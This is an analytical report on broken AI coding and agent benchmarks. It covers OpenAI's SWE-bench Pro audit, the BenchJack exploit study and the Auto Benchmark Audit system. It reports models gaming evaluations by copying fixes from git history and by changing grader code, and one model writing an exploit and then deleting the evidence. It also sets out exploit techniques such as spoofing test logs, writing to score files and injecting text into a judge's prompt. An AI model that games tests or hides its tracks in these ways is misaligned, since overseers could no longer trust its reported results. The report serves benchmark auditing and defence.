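The model may have remembered the solutions or become good at guessing the names a project's programmers would choose. Some of the 82 tasks may have been less unfair than OpenAI thought. Others may have been fixed, since Epoch AI notes on its SWE-bench page that the benchmark's developers have corrected many problems over time, although some may remain. The score alone doesn't show which of these explanations apply, so it is hard to know what a rise from 85% to 95% means.

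### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro was supposed to avoid both problems. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, including business applications and developer tools. The public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Scale AI keeps the other 1,134 private because they come from the code of startups it works with or are reserved for later tests.

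To discourage AI companies from training on the public tasks, Scale took them from projects with copyleft licenses, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its code on the same terms. Scale also had experts rewrite the tasks to make them fair. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's web page, explains that they turn the original commit messages and issue discussions into a problem statement and a list of requirements. Where necessary, they add an interface, which names the functions and classes that the tests call and would have fixed the pylint task.

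The tasks are also larger. The average reference solution changes 107 lines in four files, compared with 33 lines in the original SWE-bench. Deng and colleagues state that people verified every task and added enough context to make it solvable.

When OpenAI ran its contamination test on SWE-bench Pro for the February audit, it found fewer and milder cases than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model produced a complete reference solution. The Center for AI Safety explained in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would switch its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro because developers were already doing so.

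OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which describes the July audit, reports that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### The July audit

This time, OpenAI screened all 731 public tasks with an automatic filter, which examined each task's prompt, tests and model attempts and flagged 286 (39%) as potentially broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews.

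In one review, several agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding system, independently investigated each task. They had access to the repository and could run the tests, read nearby code and study how models had failed. This access helps show whether details missing from a prompt can be inferred from the rest of the project. A researcher then read the agents' summaries and made the final decision.

In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task. OpenAI trained them on the fault categories and borderline cases. They had to judge each task from the prompt, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis, and they passed disagreements on for further review.

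OpenAI sorts the faults into four categories: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, low-coverage tests and misleading prompts that point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading prompt from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The prompt calls for one leading space in a piece of text, but the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

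Morph describes a similar case that a user reported to Scale in August. A task from the music server Navidrome requires a function to return an empty value in a certain position, but the official test checks for a value with the ID "1". The reference solution passes because it doesn't meet the requirement.

Misleading prompts are probably a side effect of Scale's attempt to fix underspecified ones. Somebody has to turn the behaviour of existing code and tests into a list of requirements, and could get any of them wrong. These errors most affect agents that read the requirements carefully.

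### Where the two reviews differ

The agents and the researcher called 200 tasks broken, and the engineers called 249 broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks reviewed | 286 | 286 |
| Called broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Mainly low-coverage tests, share of all 731 | 4.1% (about 30 tasks) | 9.4% (about 69 tasks) |
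| Broken mainly for other reasons | about 170 tasks | about 180 tasks |

The last row is the total minus the low-coverage tasks, assuming that both reviews counted each task under one main fault. It suggests that the two reviews found nearly the same number of tasks unfair to good agents. Most of the gap between 200 and 249 comes from tests that let bad work through, which the engineers named as the main fault in more than twice as many tasks as the other review did.

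It is unclear which review was more accurate about low-coverage tests. OpenAI thinks the agents were conservative and undercounted faults in tasks that had several. The earlier studies of SWE-bench patches show that it is hard to agree on what a test should check when the prompt leaves a choice open, so some of the extra cases the engineers found may be matters of opinion. Either way, 9.4% is much higher than the 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in which UTBoost found inadequate tests, though the methods differ too much to compare the figures directly.

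OpenAI also reports that in 74% of cases, the engineers' judgments overlapped with the categories the agents flagged. This figure seems to measure agreement about the type of fault. The Decoder describes it as the two sides agreeing in 74% of cases, which sounds like agreement about whether a task is broken. The engineers often chose more than one category for a task, so some overlap is likely by chance alone.

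OpenAI writes that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 tasks, yet the engineers' total of broken tasks is 249. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but the other 37 tasks may have had faults that the engineers rated as minor.

A bigger weakness is that the engineers reviewed only tasks the filter had flagged. If they knew this, they had reason to expect faults and may have looked harder for them. OpenAI could have checked for this bias by mixing in tasks the filter had passed, much as METR mixed in human-written patches. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell how many sound tasks the engineers would have called broken.

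### The 445 tasks that the filter passed

Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the audit has no estimate of how many broken tasks the filter missed. If 5% of those tasks were broken, the engineers' count of 249 would rise to about 271, or 37% of the benchmark. If 10% were broken, the total would be about 40% of the benchmark.

If engineers had reviewed a random sample of 60 of the 445 tasks and found nothing wrong, they could have been fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the 445 were broken.

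The filter is also more likely to have missed low-coverage tests than overly strict tests or misleading prompts. It relied partly on records of models failing the tasks, and low-coverage tests cause fewer failures. The July audit improves on the February one, which considered only tasks that o3 failed, but it probably still undercounts false acceptances.

The SWE-bench Pro audit also covers only the public tasks. Scale made the 1,134 private ones in much the same way, so they may have similar faults, but outsiders can't inspect them.

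### Answers in the project's history

The four categories leave out a fault that others had already found in SWE-Bench Pro. The environments included each project's full git history, so agents could look up the fix, as Barber and Denain's interviewees had seen models do elsewhere. According to Morph, a user of mini-swe-agent, a simple program for running models on such tasks, reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited the history in 21 of 100 tasks. The maintainers closed the report six days later. The fault has less effect in SWE-agent, an older program that hides the history from the model.

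In May, the company Datacurve published its own audit of SWE-Bench Pro alongside a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. According to Morph, the audit found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had cheated in this way on more than 12% of the tasks it reviewed, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had not. Scale lists the weakness as an open issue.

Copying from the history affects a score much as contamination does, but the agent finds the answer during the test and doesn't need to have seen it in training.

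Datacurve also reported that the graders accepted incorrect work 8.5% of the time and rejected correct work 24% of the time. Morph's conclusion that roughly a third of all attempts got the wrong grade holds only if both figures are shares of all attempts. If 8.5% is the share of wrong solutions that passed and 24% the share of correct ones that failed, the overall error rate must lie between the two. Under either reading, the error rate was higher for rejecting correct work than for accepting incorrect work, which fits the mix of faults that OpenAI found.

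A fault in the harness also lowered some scores. A user reported in July that, with one way of running the benchmark, test suites that took more than 60 seconds could time out, and that the harness then recorded a failure without an error message. Slow test suites are common among the Go and JavaScript projects.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from the history. With the new benchmark, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73, according to The Decoder.

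### Replies and repairs

Scale AI does not seem to have responded directly to the July audit. In late October, the Scale Labs page still described the 731-task set and the human checks on it, and did not mention OpenAI's findings.

Scale has nevertheless changed the benchmark. According to an update note in Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* code repository, the company removed some outdated or unintended tests in February, before the audit. On 22 September, it released SWE-Bench Pro V2, which Morph describes as a set of 642 validated tasks from the same number of repositories as before. The agent now works offline, and the grader tests its patch in a fresh copy of the environment.

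V2 has 89 fewer tasks than the original set. If all 642 come from the original 731, V2 must still contain at least 111 of the 200 tasks that OpenAI's agents called broken, and at least 160 of the 249 that the engineers did. Scale may have repaired them, but its published evidence is only that the reference solution passes in all 642 tasks. As with SWE-bench, this shows that the tests accept one correct answer, but they could still reject every other one. In the Navidrome task, the reference solution passes even though the prompt contradicts the test.

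Scores on V2 are not comparable with scores on the original set, and Scale's dataset now loads V2 by default. Comparing a new score with an old one therefore requires knowing which version each developer used.

The SWE-bench team has not withdrawn SWE-bench Verified. In June, the SWE-bench site still offered it for "reliable evaluation" of coding agents, four months after OpenAI stopped using it. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed".

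Jatin Ganhotra, who writes about coding benchmarks, argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Ganhotra wants leaderboards to publish audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. For the benchmarks in both OpenAI audits, the second score would have let readers see how much the faulty tasks changed each model's result.

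OpenAI instead called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, and it named no replacement for SWE-Bench Pro. In February, it had pointed to its own GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. That approach is expensive, and outsiders cannot audit a private benchmark as they did SWE-Bench Pro.

### OpenAI's stake in the results

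OpenAI's models compete on the benchmarks it audited, and both times it turned against a benchmark that a competitor was leading. In February, Claude Opus 4.5 led GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified by 80.9% to 80.0%, according to scores listed by Morph. The July audit appeared soon after xAI's Grok 4.5 overtook OpenAI on SWE-bench Pro. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reports that Chinese internet users accused OpenAI of a double standard and of changing the exam paper because it could not bear to lose.

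The audit's timing is weak evidence that OpenAI was reacting to the launch of Grok 4.5. Morph's list has Grok 4.5 at 64.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6%, a gap of about one task. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0%, so OpenAI had a reason to dislike the benchmark whether or not Grok 4.5 passed GPT-5.6 Sol. An audit with two reviews of 286 tasks also takes longer to organize than a reaction to a competitor's launch.

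Some of the evidence does not depend on trusting OpenAI. The tasks are public, so anyone can confirm that the pylint tests import a function not named in the issue. The first contaminated model OpenAI reported was its own. Aggarwal and Hu reached a similar view of SWE-bench Verified's tests, and Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro weeks before the July audit. Datacurve reported similar findings, although it too was promoting its own benchmark.

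The percentages are harder to check independently, because OpenAI chose the tasks, ran the agents and trained the engineers. The choice of tasks in February matters most for comparisons between companies. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it could not find unfair tests that o3 happened to pass but Claude or Gemini failed. Removing the 82 tasks and rescoring every model would therefore take out the unfair tasks that hurt o3 but leave in some that hurt its competitors. The resulting scores would probably favour OpenAI's models a little, even if the reviewers judged all 82 tasks correctly. To avoid this, an auditor would have to select tasks that any of several companies' models fail, or review a random sample.

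## BenchJack: high scores on ten benchmarks without solving the tasks

The audits of SWE-bench looked mainly at how its tests treat agents that try to do the work. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to know how high an agent could score without trying. It published a report on eight benchmarks in April 2026. In May, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, extended the work to ten and described BenchJack, the program that finds the weaknesses. (Hao Wang, who led the project, is not the Wang who studied SWE-bench patches.)

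Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reproduces a chart from the April report. In the chart, the group's exploits scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. Buntz reports exactly 100% on only five benchmarks and roughly 100% on a sixth, so the chart probably rounds the sixth up.

The May paper leaves out GAIA and puts OSWorld at 100%. OSWorld may have changed in the meantime, but the group more likely found a better exploit. If so, the percentages partly measure how hard the auditors tried.

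### How BenchJack works

BenchJack directs a coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Code in the paper's experiments) to audit a benchmark's source code in three main stages.

1. **Map the evaluation.** The agent finds the official command for running the benchmark, the grading code, the task definitions and any judge model. It notes every place where something the tested agent controls reaches the grader, and lists the ID of every task.
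2. **Scan for flaws.** The agent works through eight classes of flaw and records where each one is, which tasks it affects and how severe it is. Ordinary code-scanning tools help with some classes, such as graders that run text as code, but are poor at finding errors of logic.
3. **Build and verify an exploit.** The agent writes a script that runs the benchmark and collects as many passes as it can without doing the tasks. It then checks the script against a set of rules and lists the tasks that passed.

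The main rule is that an exploit may use only what a model could see and do in an official run. The script has to start the benchmark with its official command and use the benchmark's own agent program if a working one exists. It may not edit the benchmark beforehand or assume the user set it up wrongly. Without such rules the results would be trivial, because anyone who runs a benchmark on their own computer can edit the results file.

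In these runs, a script stands in for the AI model and returns prepared replies, so a score of 100% means that some series of replies would have earned every point. The auditing agent that prepared the replies could read the benchmark's whole source code, including the grader, which a model taking the test often can't see. Wang and colleagues call this way of auditing "clairvoyant".

At least one of the ten exploits seems to break the main rule. On the WebArena tasks that a language model judges, the script that stood in for the agent's model also stood in for the judge and returned passing verdicts. An agent in an official run can't control the judge's replies. WebArena's judge has a separate weakness that an agent could use, so those tasks may still be exploitable, but this run doesn't demonstrate that.

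### The results

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks exploited |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes issues in Python projects | 500 of 500 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Makes larger changes to software | 731 of 731 |
| FrontierSWE | Completes very long programming tasks | 17 of 17 |
| Terminal-Bench | Works at a command line | 241 of 241 |
| OSWorld | Uses a desktop computer | 369 of 369 |
| WebArena | Uses websites | 812 of 812 |
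| NetArena | Manages computer networks | 5,000 of 5,030 |
| MLE-bench | Enters machine-learning competitions | 74 of 75 |
| SkillsBench | Applies coding skills | 79 of 88 |
| AgentBench | Does several kinds of task | 300 of 903 |

Wang and colleagues describe the scores on nine of the ten benchmarks as near-perfect, which slightly overstates the 89.8% on SkillsBench. Nine SkillsBench tasks were not exploited because their containers failed to load, not because their graders were stronger. The size of Terminal-Bench is unclear, since Wang and colleagues list 89 tasks in their overview and 241 in their detailed results.

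AgentBench resisted the exploit best because it combines several benchmarks with different graders. The exploit passed all 300 tasks in one of the database sets and none of the other tasks.

BenchJack also recorded 219 distinct flaws across the ten benchmarks. Most affect either a single task or every task in the benchmark.

The count of 219 flaws is less certain than the ten exploits. It comes from the scanning stage, where BenchJack labels each finding as detected but not yet verified. Wang and colleagues don't report how many findings were false alarms, and they demonstrated only the flaws that the exploits used.

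### Assumptions that fail

Wang and colleagues derived their eight classes from reported cases of reward hacking. Each class corresponds to something the benchmark's designers took for granted about the agent.

Many designers assumed the environment would still be intact when grading began. SWE-bench's harness restores the official test files before running them but keeps any other files the agent's patch added, and some kinds of files can change how the testing program reports results. In Terminal-Bench, SkillsBench and FrontierSWE, the agent has administrator rights in the container where the tests later run, so it can tamper with the tools the grader depends on.

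A related flaw is the assumption that whatever the grader reads is true. SWE-bench Verified's grader searches a log for lines reporting that a test has passed, but the log doesn't show whether the test or the agent's code wrote them. FrontierSWE takes its score from a file in a folder that the agent can write to. These two flaws, poor isolation and trust in output the agent can alter, account for most of the exploits. They are also the easiest to attack on a large scale, because the attacker doesn't need to know anything about individual tasks.

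Some graders don't guard against answers that can act as commands. AgentBench's database grader ran answers of a certain form as program code, so one reply could change how the grader compared every later answer. WebArena puts the agent's answer into the judge model's prompt without marking it off from the instructions, so text in the answer can act as instructions to the judge.

Designers also assumed that agents could not get the answers. NetArena's public code repository contains 5,000 of its questions with the correct answers. MLE-bench hides its answers, but they come from a fixed split of public competition data, so an agent with internet access could download the data and repeat the split.

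The remaining flaws concern the scoring logic. WebArena accepts long replies that contain the right word somewhere, as the 2025 checklist had already found. If MLE-bench's scoring function crashed, the harness recorded no score, and a missing score did not count as a failure. Terminal-Bench accepted a run with no test results because an empty list contains no failed tests.

The classes overlap, and Wang and colleagues don't always apply them consistently. They list SWE-bench Verified's main flaw as trust in output the agent can alter, but elsewhere they use the benchmark as their example of poor isolation, and in their detailed account they cite a gap in the scoring logic. The descriptions of the flaws are therefore more informative than a count by class.

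The group turned the classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, a list of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. It is narrower than the 2025 checklist but covers security in more depth. One item is to run an agent that returns empty replies on every task and treat any score above zero as a flaw, a test τ-bench would have failed.

### Repairing the benchmarks

Wang and colleagues then gave a second coding agent each benchmark's exploit and list of flaws and had it patch the benchmark. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found a new exploit for every patched version.

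| Benchmark | Exploitable before | Exploitable after one repair | Weakness behind the new exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | Agent and grader still share a container |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | Answers can still be recovered from public data |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | Agent still controls the grader's tools |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% | Agent still controls the grader's tools |
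| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | Grader still believes the test log |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% | Agent's code still runs inside the grader |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100% | 23% | Grader still believes the log for some Python projects |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | Some checks still run in the agent's container |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | Agent can pass impossible tasks by giving up |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% | Grader still matches short answers loosely |

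The patch for SWE-bench Verified rejected any submission that added a file from a list of suspicious files, but BenchJack found another kind of file that had the same effect and was not on the list. SkillsBench's patch deleted suspicious programs below a certain size, so BenchJack made its programs bigger.

SWE-Bench Pro's patch was more thorough. It cut off network access, kept the agent's container from writing to the folder with the evaluation files, and moved the program that reads the test log out of the container. BenchJack still found a new exploit, but it worked only on Python projects. By Wang and colleagues' count, 465 of the 731 tasks use other languages. BenchJack beat 171 of the 266 Python tasks, or 64%.

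Wang and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of whether a patch holds is whether the agent is separated from the data the grader reads, for example in different containers. This fits most of the table but not MLE-bench, where the exploitable share stayed at 99% after the patch moved the hidden answers out of the agent's container. Separation can't protect answers that anyone can work out from public data.

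The 100% result on FrontierSWE may overstate the problem because the audited setup differed from the real benchmark. The official container images were unavailable during the second audit, so the harness used bare substitutes. Several grading scripts then crashed before the new protections started, which left fake scores in place. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent would also succeed on tasks where the protections ran, because it can interfere with the programs they rely on.

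### Three rounds of repair

Wang and colleagues also alternated attack and repair for three rounds on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. The share of exploitable tasks fell in each round, ending below 10% on all four benchmarks and at zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

The paper's abstract describes this result as a fall "from near 100% to under 10%", which is wrong for AgentBench because it started at 33%. The experiment covered only the four benchmarks on which a single repair had already cut the exploitable share by more than half, and WebArena and OSWorld were below 10% before the second round began. It shows that repeated patching can bring the exploitable share below 10% on benchmarks where patching works. Wang and colleagues think the other benchmarks need a redesign.

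A share of zero means that BenchJack found no further exploit, but others may exist. In the part of AgentBench that tests agents on an operating system, for example, the first exploit passed no tasks, but after the repair BenchJack found a way to pass 135 of them. The weakness was probably there from the start, because the check scripts already ran in the agent's container. BenchJack is instructed to find one simple exploit that works on as many tasks as possible, so it had little reason to keep looking after it found the first.

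Wang and colleagues also do not report whether the patched graders still accept honest work. That is a serious gap, since a patch that made every task impossible would bring the exploitable share to zero. Some of the patches do move in that direction:

- In OSWorld, the grader compares the agent's result with an expected result, and for some tasks it fetched the expected result from the agent's own machine. The patch gives these tasks a score of zero whatever the agent does.
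- OSWorld now accepts a claim that a task is infeasible only after the agent has taken at least three other actions. An agent that correctly recognizes an impossible task straight away will fail it.
- MLE-bench now awards a gold medal only to scores strictly better than the cutoff. In one competition the cutoff is a perfect score, so nobody can win gold.

Wang and colleagues list the MLE-bench change among the fixes that worked, because it stopped the exploit from winning that competition. The change would also stop an agent that had solved the problem perfectly from winning. Anyone who adopts automatic repairs should run the reference solutions, and preferably some other correct solutions, after each round.

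### The case of IQuest-Coder-V1

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show models using these exploits in normal runs, and that some exploits might be hard for a model to devise. As evidence that the danger is real, they cite several known incidents, including one involving IQuest-Coder-V1, a family of coding models that anyone can download.

The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 first claimed that the model solved 81.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues, citing an issue filed in the model's GitHub repository, report that about a quarter of its correct answers came from searching the task repository's history and copying the official fix. aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review of the model, explains that the developers had used outdated containers that still held later versions of each project. The developers reran the benchmark in the official environment and corrected the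 score to 76.2%, the figure also given in the IQuest Coder Team's *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026).

The published score of 81.4% is 407 of the 500 tasks, so a quarter of the correct answers would be about 102. Without them, the score would have been about 61%. The rerun gave 381 correct answers, only 26 fewer than the original run. Either the model could solve about three quarters of the copied tasks by itself, or the quarter includes attempts in which it looked at the history without depending on it. The 5.2-point correction is more useful for judging the published score, while the quarter better indicates how readily the model took the shortcut.

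The IQuest Coder Team says it removed benchmark problems from its training data, but this does not help when the answers are in the test environment. The team also trained its models by reinforcement learning on software tasks, with a reward for passing the tests. If the answers were also available in those training environments, the training could have reinforced looking them up, though there is no direct evidence that this happened.

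### How models exploit benchmarks in practice

Other developers have seen similar behaviour. The AI company Poolside describes in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* how its agent, working on a SWE-Bench Pro task from the automation tool Ansible, found the commit with the fix and read the whole change. Poolside removed the extra commit history from its copies of the tasks and contacted Scale AI. The software company Superconductor reports in *preventing agent cheating* that 20 of 30 attempts with Grok 4.5 on its own benchmark showed evidence of cheating. In one attempt, the agent noticed that a later version of the project already had the feature it was supposed to build, and copied it.

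Agents on Terminal-Bench mostly found answers online. The Terminal-Bench team writes in a *leaderboard integrity update* that this is the most common loophole in submissions, because the benchmark is public and agents have internet access.

All these agents looked up the answer and left the grader alone, whereas most of BenchJack's exploits tamper with the grader or its inputs. This is probably because a model can find an existing fix more easily than a way to attack the grader. A model that reads a project's history, as programmers often do, may come across the fix by accident. To attack the grader, it needs some idea of how the grader works, which BenchJack got from the source code. Copying an existing fix is also often sensible in real work, so a model that hasn't been told to avoid it may not recognize it as cheating.

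Models have tampered with grading when they could see how they would be scored. METR found that o3 hacked the reward in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, sometimes by changing the grader's code while it ran. According to Buntz, the rate reached 100% on some tasks where the scoring function was visible. Developers also report some flaws of this kind in their private training environments.

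In another audit, Zhong, Segal and colleagues tested 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work and found that frontier models could exploit 323 of them (16%) when given only the task description. BenchJack could exploit 100% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench. The two audits cover different sets of tasks, but a large part of the gap probably comes from what each attacker could read.

Wang and colleagues misdescribe OpenAI's February audit, which they cite as a further example. OpenAI mainly found tests that reject correct solutions, a fault unrelated to reward hacking, but Wang and colleagues write that over half of the sampled tasks had tests that incorrect solutions could pass.

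### What a score of 100% means

Contamination and a weak grader are separate problems, and a new benchmark with secret tasks could have every flaw on the group's list. The flaws in SWE-bench's grader therefore matter, although one reader of the April report objected online that they hardly do because a benchmark whose data has been public for so long is worthless anyway.

A more serious objection is that the exploits assume an adversary, while most people who run benchmarks are trying to measure what a model can do. This is largely right about published scores. BenchJack's 100% on SWE-bench Verified does not show whether any model's score is inflated or whether the tasks are fair. BenchJack also scored 100% on SWE-Bench Pro, while OpenAI's reviewers found faults in about 30% of its tasks. Both figures can be correct because they count different faults.

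The exploits show that a high score doesn't prove an agent did the work. Someone has to check how it got the points, and this matters more as models get better at finding weaknesses. Buntz and the Berkeley group both mention Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which wrote an exploit when it couldn't solve a task directly and then deleted the evidence.

A benchmark's vulnerability also depends on who runs it. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and deletes all project history after the date of each issue, so an agent in that setup could not have done what IQuest-Coder-V1 did. These precautions would not stop an agent from submitting a patch that alters the test results.

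That kind of tampering would at least be visible in the patch itself. Researchers who reviewed hundreds of published SWE-bench patches in 2024 and 2025 described incomplete and mistaken fixes but no attacks on the test program. This is reasonable evidence that leaderboard scores from that period did not come from such attacks, but it provides little evidence about newer models.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers plan to have an AI judge examine the record of every passing attempt in a submission, and submitters will be able to dispute its findings. The maintainers distinguish this reward hacking by agents from cheating by submitters, such as altering the benchmark or giving an agent hints about particular tasks. Wang and colleagues are sceptical of relying on such judges, citing evidence that they are easy to fool, and prefer to fix the vulnerabilities before anyone runs the benchmark. But an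 audit of the code can only identify what an agent could have done, so checking whether a particular score is genuine still requires the records of the run.

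## Auto Benchmark Audit: automated checks of 168 benchmarks

BenchJack looked for ways to cheat. To check whether tasks are fair to agents that do the work, OpenAI had relied mainly on human reviewers, which is slow. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, gave the reading to an AI agent instead, which let them check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, reported a major flaw in 25.7% of the tasks. (Junlin Wang, the first author, is not one of the Wangs who led BenchJack and the study of SWE-bench patches.)

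### How the audit works

The system has two parts, an evidence collector and an auditor. Both run in Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.7.

Every benchmark stores its tasks differently, so the evidence collector converts them to one format. Given a benchmark's name and web address, it downloads the code, data and paper, then writes and runs a script that lists each task's prompt, its reference answer, the location of its grading files and notes on how the grading works.

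The auditor starts a new session for every task, so its verdict on one can't influence the next. It opens the files and compares the prompt with the reference solution and the tests. For each flaw, it records a category (instruction, environment or evaluation), a severity, the supporting files and a suggested repair.

For example, one task in Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, requires the agent to run Windows 3.11 in QEMU, a program that imitates a computer, and let other programs send it keystrokes. The test looks for QEMU's control channel at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`, a path not given in the prompt, so an agent that chooses any other path fails. The auditor called this a major flaw and suggested either naming the path in the prompt or making the test search for the channel.

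In static mode, the auditor reads only the task's files. In trajectory mode, it also reads the record of an agent's attempt, including the agent's reasoning, commands and test output. This can reveal faults that appear only when the task runs, such as a website that no longer responds. Static mode costs about $0.60 per task, or roughly $20,000 for all 34,285 tasks. The 25.7% figure comes from static mode.

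### The severity scale

To choose a severity, the auditor imagines giving the prompt, without the tests, to five experienced developers in the field and judges whether most would write a solution that passes the tests.

| Severity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0, none | The prompt is sufficient and the tests are fair |
| 1, minor | A competent developer could work out what the tests require, but only with deliberate effort, and some would reasonably choose something else |
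| 2, major | No amount of expertise makes up for the missing or misleading information, or the tests check the wrong thing |

A clear but very difficult task gets a 0, and so does a vague prompt that any specialist would read in the same way.

Auto Benchmark Audit's definition of a major flaw closely follows that of a 3, the worst rating in OpenAI's 2024 rubric. OpenAI also removed tasks rated 2, so Auto Benchmark Audit probably counts some flaws as minor that would have led OpenAI to remove the task.

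Wang and colleagues describe a major flaw as one that makes the task unsolvable, but some tasks with major flaws can still be solved. A task in Toolathlon, a benchmark of office-style work with many tools, asks for three researchers who fit a certain profile. The grader looks for only two names, both common, and ignores the third line. The auditor rated this flaw major although it makes the task easier. The 25.7% therefore includes both tasks that reject correct work and tasks that accept wrong work. Like OpenAI's 2024 rubric, the scale mainly measures whether tasks are fair to good developers, so it probably undercounts tasks that accept wrong work.

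### The results by domain

Some of the 168 benchmarks appear in at least two of five recent model announcements, from Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese companies. The others come from papers in the NeurIPS 2025 datasets and benchmarks track. Wang and colleagues left out benchmarks in fields such as audio and robotics, and any benchmark without a checkable answer.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Major flaw | Minor flaw at worst |
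|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medical | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Images and text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agentic and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
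| All | 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

Most of these benchmarks are not agentic. Many are sets of questions with an answer key, and their flaws are often errors in the key. For example, one question in MMMU-Pro, a set of questions about images, shows a fresco that Fra Angelico painted for a convent in Florence, but the key says it was made for a "royal palace". The coding and agentic groups together have major flaws in 1,399 of 8,378 tasks, or 16.7%, which is a better starting point for agentic benchmarks than 25.7%. This figure is still approximate, because the coding group includes sets of short programming problems.

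The overall figure also depends on how many tasks the team took from each benchmark. The team usually audited about 200 tasks from a large benchmark, so a collection of over a million reasoning problems has less weight than SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks.

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to the complexity of the environments and graders. That fits mathematics, where the answer is usually a number, but not coding, which has some of the most complicated environments and the second-lowest rate. The high rates in medicine and safety come partly from benchmarks where the auditor flagged nearly every task, such as 195 of 200 in ClinBench and 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards. Hundreds of separate faults are unlikely, so either the tasks share one fault or the auditor misunderstood how the benchmark works and repeated the mistake for each task.

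### SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2

The paper's appendix lists every benchmark. The team audited all the tasks in these:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Major flaw | Minor flaw at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 21 (4.2%) | 36 (7.2%) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 12 (4.0%) | 30 (10.0%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 5 (5.6%) | 19 (21.3%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 85 (11.6%) | 142 (19.4%) |
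| OSWorld-Verified | 369 | 60 (16.3%) | 75 (20.3%) |
| Toolathlon | 108 | 44 (40.7%) | 47 (43.5%) |

The 4.2% for SWE-bench Verified is surprisingly low, since OpenAI's engineers had reviewed only 138 of its tasks three months earlier and judged 82 of them faulty. If the engineers were right, static mode gave a major rating to at most 21 of those 82, or about a quarter. Some of the others may be among its 36 minor flaws. The auditor did flag both tasks that OpenAI had published as examples, from pylint and SymPy, without searching the web or the projects' history.

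On eight benchmarks that the team audited both ways, the share of tasks rated major was 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode than in static mode. Averaged over these benchmarks, static mode gave a major rating to only 53% of the tasks that trajectory mode rated major, and the lowest figure for a single benchmark was 29%. If trajectory mode is usually right, static mode misses nearly half of the major flaws that a recorded run would expose, although Wang and colleagues treat the overlap as a sign that static mode is robust.

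### Scores without the flagged tasks

Wang and colleagues recalculated public leaderboards after removing the tasks that trajectory mode had flagged. With both major and minor ones gone, the average score rose by about 10 points on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2. These are four of the agents on SWE-bench Verified, with their ranks:

| Agent | Public score | Without major flaws | Without major or minor flaws |
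|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar with Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% (1st) | 84.1% (1st) | 90.8% (1st) |
| EPAM with Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.8% (5th) | 81.3% (7th) | 87.5% (13th) |
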